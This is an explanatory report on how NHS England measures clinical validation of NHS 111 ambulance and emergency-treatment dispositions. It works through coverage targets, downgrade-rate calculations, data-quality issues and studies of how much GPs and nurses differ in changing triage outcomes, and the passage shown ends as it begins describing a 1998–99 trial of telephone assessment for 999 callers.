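In the 2026-27 data specification, NHS England tells providers to leave NHS 111 Online activity out of all four counts, so neither formula includes it. If a website user gets an ETC outcome, accepts a call-back and never receives it, the missed call does not count against either validation target. NHS England has set no separate coverage threshold for online ambulance and ETC outcomes.

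### What counts as remote clinical intervention?

A call counts as validated if a clinician spoke to the caller at any point during it. For the man with back pain, several quite different events would count, but some useful clinical work would not.

| What happens | Does the call count towards coverage? | Does a clinician review a first decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The call handler reaches Category 3, and a nurse rings back and reassesses him | Yes | Yes |
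| The call handler reaches Category 3, and a nurse rings back, asks one question and confirms it | Yes | Only slightly |
| A nurse answers his original call and reaches Category 3 herself | Yes, with a wait of zero | No |
| A nurse reads the notes and advises the call handler, but never speaks to him | No | Yes |
| A nurse rings three times and he does not answer | No | No |

A nurse who takes the call from the start may well assess the man better than a call handler followed by a hurried validator would. It makes sense to include his call in a measure of access to clinicians. The result is misleading only when someone reads it as the share of software recommendations that a clinician reviewed.

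The gap between contact and review could be sizeable. Suppose clinicians answer 30 of a service's 100 eligible ambulance calls from the start. Those 30 count automatically, so the service needs to review only 65 of the other 70, or 93%, to reach 95%. At the 2023/24 threshold of 75%, it needed to review just 45 of the 70, or 64%. A higher target leaves less room for the two rates to differ, so the 2026 threshold has narrowed the gap even though the definition hasn't changed.

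Calls that clinicians answer first also lower the recorded average wait. If those 30 calls have a wait of zero and the other 65 callers wait 40 minutes each, the recorded average is about 27 minutes.

The national figures do not show how many such calls there are. Providers count each triaged call once, by the type of staff who gave the final disposition, so calls that a nurse answers from the start are counted together with calls that a nurse takes over from a call handler. Providers also report warm transfers and call-backs, but only as totals across all outcomes. To separate contact from review, NHS England would need to count the Category 3, Category 4 and ETC dispositions that call handlers reached, and how many of those callers then spoke to a clinician.

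Conversely, suppose the nurse sees in the man's record that he takes a blood thinner and tells the call handler to request a more urgent ambulance immediately. She has reviewed and changed the decision, but the service gets no credit because she didn't speak to him. In 2022-23 NHS England counted this kind of clinical input separately, including advice to call handlers and reviews of assessment notes, but it dropped the count in April 2023.

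### Should NHS England measure contact or results?

None of the current indicators sets a target for how often validators change an outcome or how often they are right, though providers record changed outcomes.

There are good reasons for the targets to count coverage, meaning whether a clinician validated the call, rather than the decision made. If NHS England asked validators to downgrade half of all ambulance dispositions, a nurse who was behind on the target would have a reason to refuse an ambulance to someone who needed it. A coverage target avoids this because the call counts whether she raises, lowers or confirms the disposition. Coverage is also simple to measure, because the provider's system already records whether a clinician took part. Checking whether she was right would require following the patient through hospital or GP records and then agreeing on what the right decision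 would have been.

Earlier sets of indicators came close to including a target for lower outcomes. In 2018 NHS England wanted at least 40% of the calls that clinicians triaged to end in self-care advice. It lowered this to 15% in 2021 and kept it there in 2023/24. The indicator covered all such calls, not only validated ones, but validators helped the service meet it when they changed an ambulance or emergency department outcome to self-care advice. It is no longer among the six indicators, so NHS England's targets reward downgrading less now than they did in 2018.

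A service can meet a coverage target with very brief calls. Two minutes spent confirming an ambulance counts as much towards the target as fifteen minutes spent finding out that the patient has an ectopic pregnancy. A manager who needs another twenty calls by the end of the month therefore has an incentive to pick the short ones.

A 95% target also leaves clinicians almost no discretion over whom to ring. Unlike a 999 control room, where a navigator picks the calls for validation, a 111 service has to reach nearly everyone with a Category 3 or 4 disposition, including an 85-year-old on the floor with an obvious hip fracture. The remaining 5% has to cover every caller who doesn't answer and every caller for whom no clinician is free.

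On balance, coverage is a reasonable minimum standard, since a validator can't correct a mistake in a call that never reaches them. A time limit would make it safer, because a patient who waits two hours for validation currently counts the same as one who waits five minutes. Coverage, calculated as E20 divided by E19, doesn't measure whether validators make good decisions, so that needs a separate check. In 2018 NHS England required providers to audit a random sample of each clinician's patient contacts, and wanted auditors to consider whether the patient had received the right disposition. Reviewers can judge that from a recording of the call.

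### National performance against the targets

NHS England's monthly statistical note for June 2026 gives headline figures for NHS 111 but no result for either validation target, so it does not show whether England is meeting the 95% and 80% thresholds. NHS England publishes the KPI results in a separate spreadsheet, which its *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection (IUCADC inc. NHS111) Statistics* (2026) lists with data up to July 2026. NHS England's *IUCADC Publication Timetable 2026 27* (2026) lists 8 October as the release date for the full August figures.

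The 45.5% rate of clinician contact in June is a share of all triaged calls, including those that ended with a pharmacist or a dentist, so it does not measure validation coverage and cannot be compared with the target. If 250 of every 1,000 triaged calls were eligible for validation, the roughly 455 callers who spoke to a clinician could include all 250 eligible callers or none of them, so coverage could in principle be anything from zero to 100%.

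Clinicians assessed 45.5% of triaged calls, which is below the 50% that NHS England wanted until at least 2023/24. NHS England has since dropped that indicator. Self-care advice after a clinician's assessment was at 14.4% in June, slightly below the former 15% threshold if the figure is still calculated in the same way.

The headline note does cover two of the current indicators, both about answering the phone, and NHS 111 missed the standard for both in June. Callers waited an average of 81 seconds for an answer, against a standard of 20, and 4.6% gave up, against a standard of 3%. NHS England's provisional July figures were almost identical, at 80 seconds and 4.6%.

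An area with unusually low coverage may have a problem with its records rather than with its clinicians. One lead organisation in each area collects the figures, even where different companies answer the calls and employ the clinicians. If the clinicians' company sends incomplete records, a caller who spoke to a nurse may be counted as one who didn't. NHS England publishes the suppliers' comments on missing data in the notes to the spreadsheet.

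## How often do clinicians change the outcome?

NHS England's headline monthly notes and its annual summary for 2025/26 do not give the share of dispositions that clinicians raised or lowered. Anyone who wants a rate for England or for one area has to calculate it from the counts in the monthly spreadsheets that NHS England publishes. The worked example below shows how, using invented counts, so its results are not estimates of the real rates.

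Four GPs in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough reviewed 1,474 callers with an A&E disposition and sent only 27% of them to A&E (Anderson and Roland, *Potential for advice from doctors to reduce the number of patients referred*, BMJ Open, 2015). The study is more than a decade old and did not cover ambulance dispositions.

The headline shares of final dispositions are a poor guide to how often clinicians change the outcome. According to NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, April 2026* (2026), the ambulance share fell from 11.9% in March 2026 to 11.3% in April, when the 95% target took effect. The drop was probably seasonal rather than a result of validators cancelling more ambulances, because the share was 11.4% in April 2025, before that target existed, and the proportion of callers who spoke to a clinician fell slightly between March and April 2026.

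### Calculating the rates

Providers count the Category 3 and 4 calls that a clinician raised to Category 1 or 2 (E23) and those that ended without an ambulance (E24). Dividing each by E20, the number of Category 3 and 4 callers who spoke to a clinician, gives the upgrade and downgrade rates. There is no count of upheld dispositions, so they have to be calculated by subtracting E23 and E24 from E20.

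| First disposition | Raised | Lowered | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 3 or 4 ambulance | E23 / E20 | E24 / E20 | (E20 − E23 − E24) / E20 |
| ETC, until March 2026 | E28 / E27 | E29 / E27 | (E27 − E28 − E29) / E27 |
| ETC, since April 2026 | (E40 + E41) / E27 | E29 / E27 | (E27 − E40 − E41 − E29) / E27 |

The ETC formula changed because NHS England split one of the counts. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection* (2025) defined E28 as the number of ETC callers whom a clinician moved to an ambulance of any category. Since April 2026, providers have counted Category 1 and 2 ambulances in E40 and Category 3 and 4 ambulances in E41. The woman with a suspected ectopic pregnancy would be in E40. A frail man who needs A&E but can't safely get there alone might be in E41, although he is no sicker than the call handler thought. E40 is therefore the better indication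 of how often the first triage missed an emergency, but there are no figures for it before April 2026.

The remainder in the last column is larger than the number of dispositions that clinicians considered and agreed with. If a clinician moves a patient from Category 3 to Category 4, the urgency is lower but the call stays in the same group. An ETC call also stays in its group when the clinician extends the time frame from one hour to twelve, or sends the patient to an urgent treatment centre instead of A&E. The remainder also includes calls that a clinician answered from the start, which usually had no earlier decision to change. Because the remainder is calculated by subtraction, it would also include any call for which a service failed to record the outcome of the clinician's assessment.

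### When "no ambulance" still means emergency care

E24 counts everyone who no longer has an ambulance disposition, including the man with back pain if his daughter drives him to A&E. That change reduces the number of ambulance patients but not the number of emergency department patients.

Until April 2026, the collection reported E24 as a single total, which did not separate patients referred elsewhere for care from those who looked after themselves at home. NHS England now splits E24 into ETC (E35), primary care (E36), another service, including same day emergency care (E37), other outcomes (E38) and self-care (E39).

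Subtracting E35 from E24 leaves the callers who had neither an ambulance nor an ETC disposition at the end. Some of them still went to hospital, because E37 covers both same day emergency care and services outside hospital. E35, like every ETC count, includes people sent to urgent treatment centres. The new items cover only April to July 2026 so far, so they can't yet give an annual figure, and there are no earlier figures to compare them with.

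ETC calls have a matching set of items. E29 counts callers who ended with something less urgent than an ETC, and since April it has been the sum of primary care (E42), another service (E43), other outcomes (E44) and self-care (E45). An ETC caller counts as lowered only if they end up outside emergency care, while an ambulance caller counts even if sent to an ETC instead. E24/E20 could therefore be higher than E29/E27 even if clinicians were equally willing to keep both groups out of emergency care. It is fairer to compare (E24 − E35)/E20 with E29/E27.

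### A worked example

Suppose a service has 1,000 calls in one month with an initial Category 3 or 4 disposition, and clinicians speak to 800 of those callers. It also has 1,500 calls with an initial ETC disposition, and clinicians speak to 1,000 of those callers.

| Outcome after speaking to a clinician | Ambulance calls (invented) | ETC calls (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 or 2 ambulance | 40 | 30 |
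| Category 3 or 4 ambulance | 280 | 50 |
| ETC | 200 | 400 |
| Primary care | 160 | 330 |
| Another service, including same day emergency care | 40 | 60 |
| Other outcome | 20 | 30 |
| Self-care | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 1,000 |

Clinicians downgraded 480 of the 800 ambulance calls (60%) to an outcome without an ambulance, raised 5% and left 35% in Category 3 or 4. They downgraded 52% of ETC calls, raised 8% to an ambulance and left 40% unchanged. Clinicians seem to change ambulance outcomes more readily, although a smaller share of ambulance callers ended with neither an ambulance nor an ETC disposition (280 of 800, or 35%, compared with 52% of ETC callers).

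The downgrade rate depends just as much on the denominator. The 200 ambulance callers who never spoke to a clinician kept their first disposition, so the 480 downgrades are 60% of the 800 callers who spoke to a clinician but 48% of all 1,000 eligible callers. If clinicians had answered 200 of those 800 calls from the start and kept their own Category 3 or 4 dispositions, only 600 callers would have had a second assessment, and the 480 downgrades would be 80% of that group.

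| What counts as a downgrade | Share of all 1,000 eligible calls | Share of 800 callers who spoke to a clinician | Share of 600 second assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ambulance (480 calls) | 48% | 60% | 80% |
| No ambulance and no ETC (280 calls) | 28% | 35% | 47% |

All six percentages describe the same month's work. The first column is the most relevant to the effect on ambulance demand, and the last to how often clinicians disagree with the first triage, though the last can't be obtained from the national items.

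The 40 callers whom clinicians raised to Category 1 or 2 still get one ambulance each, but sooner. But 80 of the ETC callers now have an ambulance disposition that they did not have before. Validation has removed 480 ambulances from the first group and added 80 in the second, so the net reduction is 400, which counting only the downgrades would overstate by a fifth.

Rates can also change when clinicians' judgement has not. Suppose the next year the service's clinicians speak to 950 of its 1,000 ambulance callers. The extra 150 are mostly people whom the service used to send straight to the ambulance service because they plainly needed an ambulance, and clinicians cancel the ambulance for 40 of them. Downgrades rise from 480 to 520, or from 48% to 52% of eligible calls, but fall from 60% to 55% as a share of callers who spoke to a clinician. Many services may have had to include more of these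 callers to meet the 95% target, so a fall in E24/E20 after April 2026 would not by itself show that clinicians had become more cautious.

### Differences between areas

The spreadsheets contain figures for each contract area, so one can calculate the spread between areas as well as a national rate. Some of that spread will come from differences in how services keep records. NHS England's *IUC ADC April 2025* (2025) collects the comments data suppliers attached to their returns, and several describe issues that affect the counts used here.

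In the North West, the providers that answer calls are separate from those that do most of the clinical assessment. Only two of the area's clinical providers appear to have supplied a usable figure for E20 that month. Two others returned zero and the rest left the field blank. Some providers were also not reporting E27. If a provider reports the ambulances its clinicians cancelled but not the callers they spoke to, the area's downgrade rate will be too high and could exceed 100%. If it reports the callers but not the cancelled ambulances, clinicians will seem to change very little.

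In the Midlands, the data return covered the 111 provider but not the separate clinical assessment services. Clinicians in those services could have changed an outcome without the change appearing in the national figures.

North East Ambulance Service completed more ETC validations a day in April 2025 than in any month since March 2024, but its coverage percentage was much lower because the denominator grew when the service began including subcontractors' activity that month. NHS England's *IUCADC Data Quality Statement February 2024* (2024) records a different problem with the North East figures a year earlier. The supplier could not separate some NHS 111 Online cases from its telephone calls, so it counted them in E26 even though they never went through the validation counted in E27. That would have lowered the share of all ETC calls whose outcome clinicians changed, but not the share changed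 among callers they spoke to.

The same ambulance service also told NHS England that clinicians assessed some cases, judged validation inappropriate and sent them to 999 immediately, without ringing the caller. These clinicians in effect agreed with the software that an ambulance was needed, but the cases do not count as remote clinical intervention. Excluding them raises the apparent downgrade rate, because they are some of the clearest agreements. If the invented service had another 100 such cases and counted them, its rate would drop from 60% to 53%.

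A rate calculated from an old copy of the spreadsheet may also differ from one calculated today, because of later corrections. According to NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection (IUCADC including NHS111) Statistics* (2024), revisions to the April 2024 to March 2025 figures affected every validation item and all but three of the items overall.

Given these problems, a league table of areas would be hard to defend. It is safer to follow one area over time, using months in which the same providers supplied both the numerator and the denominator, and to read the supplier's comments before interpreting a sudden change.

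### The Cambridgeshire and Peterborough study

Anderson and Roland studied a small service in which every review was a genuine second assessment. Between September and December 2014, GPs worked in the local NHS 111 call centre from 6.30pm to 10pm on weekdays and from 8am to 10pm at weekends and on public holidays. The organisers chose these hours after looking at when callers received A&E dispositions. Callers received about one an hour for most of the week, but five an hour on weekday evenings and six an hour during the day at weekends.

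When NHS Pathways produced an A&E disposition, the call handler told the patient that a GP would ring back. The patient was to go to A&E if no call came within 30 minutes or if the symptoms got worse. The GP, who in many cases could open the patient's medical record, assessed the patient by telephone using clinical judgement. The study excluded calls in which the call handler had already consulted a clinical adviser.

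| GP's recommendation | Callers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A&E | 400 | 27% |
| Out-of-hours GP clinic | 589 | 40% |
| Minor illness and injury unit | 76 | 5% |
| Self-care or another alternative | 409 | 28% |
| Total | 1,474 | 100% |

The GPs therefore recommended something other than A&E for 1,074 callers, or 73%. (The paper uses 1,072 in its cost calculation, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

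Pulse's *Three-quarters of NHS 111 referrals to A&E are unnecessary* overstates this result. The GPs thought 73% of the callers could go somewhere other than A&E, but they still wanted 45% of all callers to see someone at a clinic or minor injuries unit. Anderson and Roland had no data on what happened to the patients afterwards, so they could not judge whether the GPs or the call handlers had been right. Some of the people the GPs redirected may have had serious conditions that needed hospital care.

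The number of downgrades here also depends on whether a minor illness and injury unit belongs to the ETC group, as an urgent treatment centre does. If so, the GPs lowered 998 dispositions, or 68%, and the other 76 callers count as unchanged. The results have no separate line for ambulances, so they do not show whether the GPs found anyone sicker than the software had suggested.

With 1,474 cases, chance alone would move the 27% figure by only about two percentage points either way. The choice of GPs is a greater source of uncertainty, because four GPs made all the decisions and a different four might have been more or less willing to keep patients away from hospital. Anderson also led the commissioning of NHS 111 for the local health body that paid for the GPs' time, so the people who set up the service were also evaluating it. This overlap doesn't invalidate the counts.

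It is also unclear how many eligible callers the GPs missed. At the hourly rates in the paper, four full months of these sessions would have produced roughly 4,500 A&E dispositions, about three times the number reviewed. The sessions may have started partway through September, and some callers would have dropped out because a clinical adviser had already been involved or the GP didn't ring in time. The 73% therefore applies only to the people the GPs reached.

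The high rate of changed outcomes does not show that the scheme saved money. The GPs' time cost £41,416, and Anderson and Roland put the potential saving to A&E at £52,528, using £49 for each attendance avoided. To cover the cost of the GPs, about 845 (79%) of the redirected callers would have had to avoid an A&E visit that they would otherwise have made. But earlier research cited in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* found that fewer than 70% of patients with an ambulance referral or advice to attend an emergency department went on to attend one. At 70%, the saving would have been about £37,000, less than the GPs cost, even before paying for the 589 clinic appointments.

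### Why the rates differ

#### The calls that clinicians review

How often clinicians change the outcome depends partly on whether the call handler has already had clinical advice. In Cambridgeshire, every case came from a call handler who had followed the software without such advice, so the GPs could still correct any overcautious outcomes it had produced. If the call handlers had already consulted a nurse about the doubtful cases, the GPs would have had fewer outcomes to change.

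Suppose clinicians in two services make identical decisions, downgrading 20% of ambulance dispositions for falls and 70% of those for back or stomach pain. One service reviews equal numbers of fall and pain calls, so its downgrade rate is 45%. The other chooses pain calls for 80% of its reviews, so its rate is 60%.

For the same reason, rates from other groups of 111 callers do not apply to Category 3 and 4 or ETC calls. Sexton and colleagues found a downgrade rate of 74% among calls that NHS 111 had passed to urgent care providers for a clinician's assessment. Medway Council published a review of a South East Coast Ambulance Service project from the winter of 2014-15, in which paramedics rang patients in the second most urgent group of 111 calls transferred to 999. They rang before the service sent an ambulance and could raise or lower the priority. Paramedics are likely to find fewer ambulances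 to cancel in that group than among Category 4 patients, and to have more reason to worry about delaying an ambulance to make the call.

#### The clinician

The Cambridgeshire reviewers were experienced GPs, and many of their decisions were ones that out-of-hours GPs make routinely, such as whether a feverish child can wait for a clinic appointment. Nurses and paramedics now do much of the validation in 111. The 2014 result can't show whether they would redirect as many patients, and the national counts don't separate clinicians by type.

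#### Where else the patient can go

A clinician can only send a patient somewhere other than A&E if another suitable service exists and has room. In Cambridgeshire, out-of-hours clinics took 589 of the 1,474 callers, more than A&E did. If those clinics had been closed or full and the GPs had sent all 589 to A&E instead, the share redirected would have fallen from 73% to 33%, with no change in how ill the GPs thought the patients were. Some of those patients could probably have waited for their own GP, so the real share would have been between the two. A low downgrade rate in a rural area may therefore reflect a shortage of clinics more than cautious clinicians.

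#### Time of day and workload

The study covered evenings and weekends, when out-of-hours clinics are running and most family doctors' surgeries are closed. It did not test validation at 3am, when fewer services are open and patients who can wait may have to wait until morning, or on a weekday afternoon, when a patient's own practice might have an appointment. A single average rate for the whole week does not show these differences.

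Workload affects which callers get a review. HUC, which supplies the 111 data for Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, told NHS England in 2025 that the same clinicians handled validation and calls from people who needed to speak to a clinician urgently, so a surge in urgent calls left less time for validation. North East Ambulance Service was directing its clinicians to the work where it expected the most benefit, and gave ambulance validation as an example. If a busy service prioritises the callers most likely to have their outcome lowered, its downgrade rate among reviewed calls will rise while the share of calls it reviews falls.

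## How much does the result depend on which clinician takes the call?

Nurses who use the same software and take similar calls can reach quite different results. The most detailed evidence comes from Sexton and colleagues, who analysed calls to four urgent care providers in England between April 2019 and October 2020. Their figures imply that a nurse near the low end of the range would lower the urgency of an average call 57% of the time, and a nurse near the high end 86%.

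The study is relevant here because it compares individual clinicians, which is not possible with the national validation counts. Its 74% downgrade rate does not apply to Category 3, Category 4 or ETC dispositions, because the study did not cover those calls.

### The calls and what the nurses changed

At the four providers, 259 nurses triaged 289,810 calls. All of them used Odyssey, a program that prompts the nurse with questions and recommends an urgency level, but the nurse chooses the final level. Three of the providers had records of the questions and answers, covering 177,786 calls. Of these calls, 98,946 had a single NHS Pathways code that the researchers could compare with the nurse's decision. Another 66,687 had no code because they came from other services, and 12,153 had more than one code.

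The University of Warwick ran the project with Advanced Health and Care, the company that supplies Odyssey. One of the four researchers also directs a unit at the company, but he took no part in retrieving or analysing the data. The company probably did not want to find that nurses using its product disagree this much.

To compare the two assessments, the researchers converted each NHS Pathways code into one of Odyssey's seven urgency levels.

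| Urgency level | After the call handler's triage | After the nurse's triage |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | none | 2.0% |
| Care within 1 hour | 36.9% | 3.7% |
| Care within 2 hours | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Care within 4–6 hours | 16.0% | 38.2% |
| Same day, within 24 hours | 11.4% | 11.6% |
| Routine appointment | 0.4% | 11.2% |
| Self-care or no urgency | 1.1% | 18.7% |

The nurses lowered the urgency of 74% of the calls, raised it for 12% and left it unchanged for 15%. They lowered 92% of the calls that started at "within 1 hour", and moved 17% of them to the lowest level. They raised 63% of the calls that started at self-care, and moved 9% of the same-day calls to an emergency outcome or care within two hours.

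Symptoms affected nurses' decisions in the expected direction. Compared with calls about abdominal pain, the odds that a nurse would raise the urgency were 2.7 times as high for chest pain and 1.6 times as high for breathlessness. The odds of lowering it were 2.2 times as high for earache and 1.9 times as high for dizziness. Nurses were also more likely to lower the urgency of calls about young children and to raise it for calls on Saturdays.

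### What the 74% figure measures

Calls near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise. A call that starts at "within 1 hour", as 37% did, can drop five levels but rise only one. A self-care call can only rise. The 63% figure for self-care calls represents only 654 calls, fewer than 1% of the total.

A caller's starting level would strongly affect the chance of moving down even if the nurses' decisions were random. If those decisions were assigned to callers at random, in the proportions shown in the right-hand column of the table, 94% of callers who started at one hour would move down, compared with 80% at two hours, about 42% at 4–6 hours and about 30% at the same-day level. Overall, the random decisions would lower 72% of calls, raise 14% and leave 14% unchanged, which is very close to the real result.

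The 74% therefore mainly reflects the different shares of callers that the two assessments put at each level. It would have been almost as high if the nurses' decisions had been unrelated to the first code. The decisions were somewhat related to it, because shuffling them among callers would have moved 81% of self-care calls to a more urgent level, rather than 63%, and 20% of same-day calls to care within two hours or sooner, rather than 9%. But callers first coded "within 1 hour" ended in the self-care group almost as often as callers in general (17% compared with 19%).

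#### A deadline for a conversation

The time frame in an NHS Pathways code sometimes refers to something different from the nurse's time frame. With some primary care codes, the caller is told to "speak to" a service, and with others to "contact" it. NHS England (2015) listed both kinds for 6, 12 and 24 hours.

In a list of primary care codes that NHS Digital drew up for appointment booking, Dx11 means "speak to a primary care service within 1 hour", but the "contact" code with the shortest deadline, Dx05, allows two hours. In many of the study's "within 1 hour" calls, the deadline was therefore probably for speaking to a clinician, rather than for being examined or treated by one.

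A father might ring 111 about his daughter's earache and be given a Dx11 outcome. If a nurse rings back 40 minutes later and asks him to bring the girl to a clinic within six hours, the comparison would record a downgrade of two levels, even though the nurse met the Dx11 deadline and may agree entirely with the first assessment.

The main text of the 2023 article groups the codes by time frame and has no separate totals for "speak to" and "contact" codes, so it does not show how many downgrades arose this way. A rough check is to leave out every call that started at one hour. The nurses lowered 39,442 of the remaining 62,522 calls, or 63%. This smaller figure may still be inflated, because another code, Dx12, is for speaking to a primary care service within two hours. But leaving out the one-hour calls also removes any in which the nurse did disagree about how soon the patient needed care.

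#### Other mismatches between the scales

NHS Pathways has 12-hour codes, but Odyssey has no category between 4–6 hours and 24 hours. The researchers converted the codes by hand, with help from a clinician on the team, and had to move each 12-hour code to a shorter or longer timeframe. That choice can determine whether a nurse who selects same-day care is counted as lowering the call's urgency or leaving it unchanged.

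Despite its name, Odyssey's bottom level also includes advice to contact a different service, so some of the people nurses moved there may still have needed to see someone.

Comparing two programs can't separate the clinician's judgement from the software either. O'Cathain, Webber and colleagues (2003), in *NHS Direct*, gave nurses in four call centres the same 119 scenarios, based on 999 calls in the lowest priority category. NHS Direct was a nurse-staffed helpline that came before NHS 111. Each group of nurses used a different program, and the share of calls they sent to A&E ranged from 22% with one program to 44% with another. Some of that difference may have been due to the nurses. Sexton and colleagues also point out that their results may not apply to services that use software other than Odyssey.

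### How far the nurses differed from one another

All the nurses in the 2023 study used Odyssey and faced the same conversion of codes, so those problems explain less of the variation between nurses. Sexton and colleagues estimated each nurse's tendency to raise or lower calls after adjusting for the patient's age, sex, deprivation and symptom, as well as the provider, day and time. They also adjusted for the length of the call and how many calls the nurse had handled. Because they adjusted for the provider, the estimates describe differences among nurses within the same organisation.

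Sexton and colleagues expressed the spread between nurses as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Among the middle 95% of nurses, the odds of lowering a call were 4.71 times as high at one end of the range as at the other. The ratio was 5.15 for raising a call and 55 for choosing an "urgent" outcome, meaning care within six hours.

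To convert these ratios into percentages, suppose that an average nurse lowers 74% of calls. Her odds of lowering a call are 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.85. If she is midway between the two ends of the range, each end differs from her by the square root of 4.71, which is 2.17:

- low end: 2.85 / 2.17 = 1.31, and 1.31 / (1 + 1.31) = 57%
- high end: 2.85 × 2.17 = 6.18, and 6.18 / (1 + 6.18) = 86%

The figures for all three decisions in the table come from the same method. The last column gives the unadjusted range for the middle half of nurses.

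| Nurse's decision | Odds ratio | Average nurse | Low end | High end | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the urgency | 4.71 | 74% | 57% | 86% | 69–79% |
| Raise the urgency | 5.15 | 12% | 6% | 24% | 8–14% |
| Choose care within 6 hours | 55 | 53% | 13% | 89% | 38–70% |

The conversion assumes that nurses' tendencies are spread evenly around the average on the statistical model's scale (the logarithm of the odds), and that the average nurse's rate matches the rate for all calls. It also describes an average call, and nurses differ less on clear-cut ones. If the average nurse would lower a particular call 95% of the time, the range is only about 90% to 98%.

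The figures for the middle half of nurses probably give extra weight to busy nurses, because the article reports a mean of 1,051 calls with a first code per nurse, whereas dividing 98,946 calls by 253 nurses gives 391. Even so, the spread is too wide to be explained by chance. If every nurse took 391 calls and had the same habits, the middle half would lower between about 72% and 76% of their calls.

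Sexton and colleagues call the individual nurse the strongest predictor of whether the urgency changes. That is true when comparing nurses near the two extremes. Between nurses at the 25th and 75th percentiles, the odds of lowering a call's urgency differ by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than the difference between calls about earache and calls about abdominal pain. Most callers would therefore have a fairly similar chance of a downgrade, but a minority would reach a nurse who downgrades calls much more or much less often than average.

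#### Why the ratio for urgent outcomes is so large

The ratio of 55 is compatible with the ratios of about 5 because they measure different things. Suppose one nurse usually tells callers with moderate symptoms to see someone within six hours, and her colleague tells similar callers to see someone the same day. Most calls started at one or two hours, so both nurses would record a downgrade and their downgrade rates could be identical. Only the first nurse's decisions would count as urgent, because the boundary is at six hours. The 4–6 hour level was also the most common final outcome, so a small difference in habit near that boundary affects many calls.

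The ratio for urgent outcomes also includes calls from services other than NHS 111. If some nurses took more of those calls than others, part of the spread between nurses may come from differences between their callers.

#### What the adjustments leave out

The adjustments for downgrading did not include the first code, which has a large effect on how far a call can be downgraded. Suppose two nurses make the same decisions, each lowering 92% of one-hour calls and 63% of all others. If one-hour calls make up 60% of the first nurse's work and 20% of the second's, the first lowers 80% of her calls and the second lowers 69% of his. A provider that gave its most urgent calls to certain nurses could produce a gap like this without any difference in judgement.

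Recorded symptoms are also only a rough guide to how ill a caller is, since "abdominal pain" covers both indigestion and appendicitis. The adjustments did not separate calls before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, so nurses who worked mainly in one period may have had a different mix of patients. Some of these differences between patients would even out over hundreds of calls if nurses took whichever caller was next in the queue. The differences are unlikely to explain a range as wide as 13% to 89%, but the true spread between nurses may be narrower than the published ratios.

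### Why might nurses differ?

The researchers had no information about the nurses' clinical background or experience, but an older study of NHS Direct did. In *Do different types of nurses give different triage decisions in NHS Direct?*, O'Cathain, Nicholl and colleagues analysed 60,794 calls taken by 296 nurses and interviewed 24 nurses. The nurses advised self-care in 40% of calls overall, but the most cautious tenth did so in 22% or fewer. They found no evidence that a nurse's gender, length of experience at NHS Direct or background in hospital or community care affected these decisions. The interviews suggested that a nurse's attitude to risk might affect them, but the study left this as a hypothesis for later work.

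Nurses also differ in how closely they follow the software. In *A mixed-methods evaluation of urgent care delivered through telephone based digital triage*, Sexton, Atherton and colleagues report substantial variation in how often clinicians overrode Odyssey's recommendation and how often they changed the first urgency level.

The way a nurse conducts the conversation may matter too. Sexton, Dale and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 patients and carers in England and Northern Ireland for *Exploring two-step and one-step urgent care telephone triage*. One man praised a nurse for leaving silences for him to fill, because even irrelevant details might contain a clue. A nurse who kept to quick yes-or-no questions might have heard a different account of the same illness and chosen a different outcome, even with the same attitude to risk. A woman who later needed hospital admission thought that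 another nurse might have handled her call differently. Neither interview can show how often a nurse's approach changes the outcome.

### Later evidence from hospital records

*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (2025) linked the same 98,946 calls to hospital records to find patients who were admitted within 24 hours of a nurse giving them an outcome less urgent than six hours. Among the middle 95% of nurses, the odds of this were about 16 times as high at the top of the range as at the bottom. The ratio was about 8 when the measure was instead whether an emergency department judged that the patient needed immediate or very urgent care. The odds also varied by provider, and were between five and seven times as high at one as at another.

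These ratios partly reflect the variation found in the 2023 study. A nurse who rarely chooses care within six hours has more patients in the less urgent group, so more of her patients could end up in hospital after a less urgent outcome. A higher rate does not by itself mean that she is worse at recognising serious illness. Greater familiarity with Odyssey did not clearly help. Nurses who had handled more than 2,500 calls had somewhat higher odds than those who had handled 1,000 to 1,800, although the overall evidence for an effect of call numbers was weak.

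### What this means for small studies of validation

If validators vary as much as these nurses, the result of a small study depends heavily on who takes part. In Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, four GPs redirected 73% of callers away from A&E. If GPs differ as much as the nurses did in how often they lowered calls, the standard deviation between individual GPs would be about 8 percentage points. For the average of four GPs sharing the work equally, it would be about 4. A different four could therefore easily have redirected anywhere from 65% to 81% of the same callers. A longer study with the same four GPs would have done little to narrow that range.

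## Are patients safe when a clinician lowers the urgency?

Most patients are probably safe, but no published study seems to have followed NHS 111 callers whose Category 3, Category 4 or ETC disposition a validator lowered, and counted how many died, went into hospital or rang again within 72 hours. The evidence is indirect. It comes from two older schemes for 999 calls and from research comparing clinicians with call handlers across all types of NHS 111 call.

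### Three risks that pull against each other

Patients can be harmed in three ways. A nurse may cancel the ambulance for the man with back pain when he has a broken vertebra. He may instead be bleeding internally while his case waits 50 minutes in the clinical queue. Or, if nobody validates the call, an ambulance may take him to hospital with a strained muscle while a woman nearby who is having a stroke waits for the next one.

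Reducing one of these risks can increase another. If nurses spend longer on each call, they will probably make fewer wrong downgrades, but the queue will grow. If the service sends every ambulance immediately, nobody waits for a validator, but fewer vehicles are free for emergencies.

A wrong downgrade affects callers who lose the ambulance or A&E visit, while a delay matters most to patients who turn out to need the ambulance. A study that followed only downgraded callers would miss those patients, as well as the woman with the stroke.

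### The trial of telephone assessment for "non-serious" 999 calls

Ambulance services in London and the West Midlands tried out telephone assessment between April 1998 and May 1999. *Computer assisted assessment and advice for "non-serious" 999 ambulance service callers* (Dale, Higgins and colleagues, 2003) reported the possible effect on ambulance dispatch. *Safety of telephone consultation for "non-serious" emergency ambulance service patients* (Dale, Williams and colleagues, 2004) reported the safety results.

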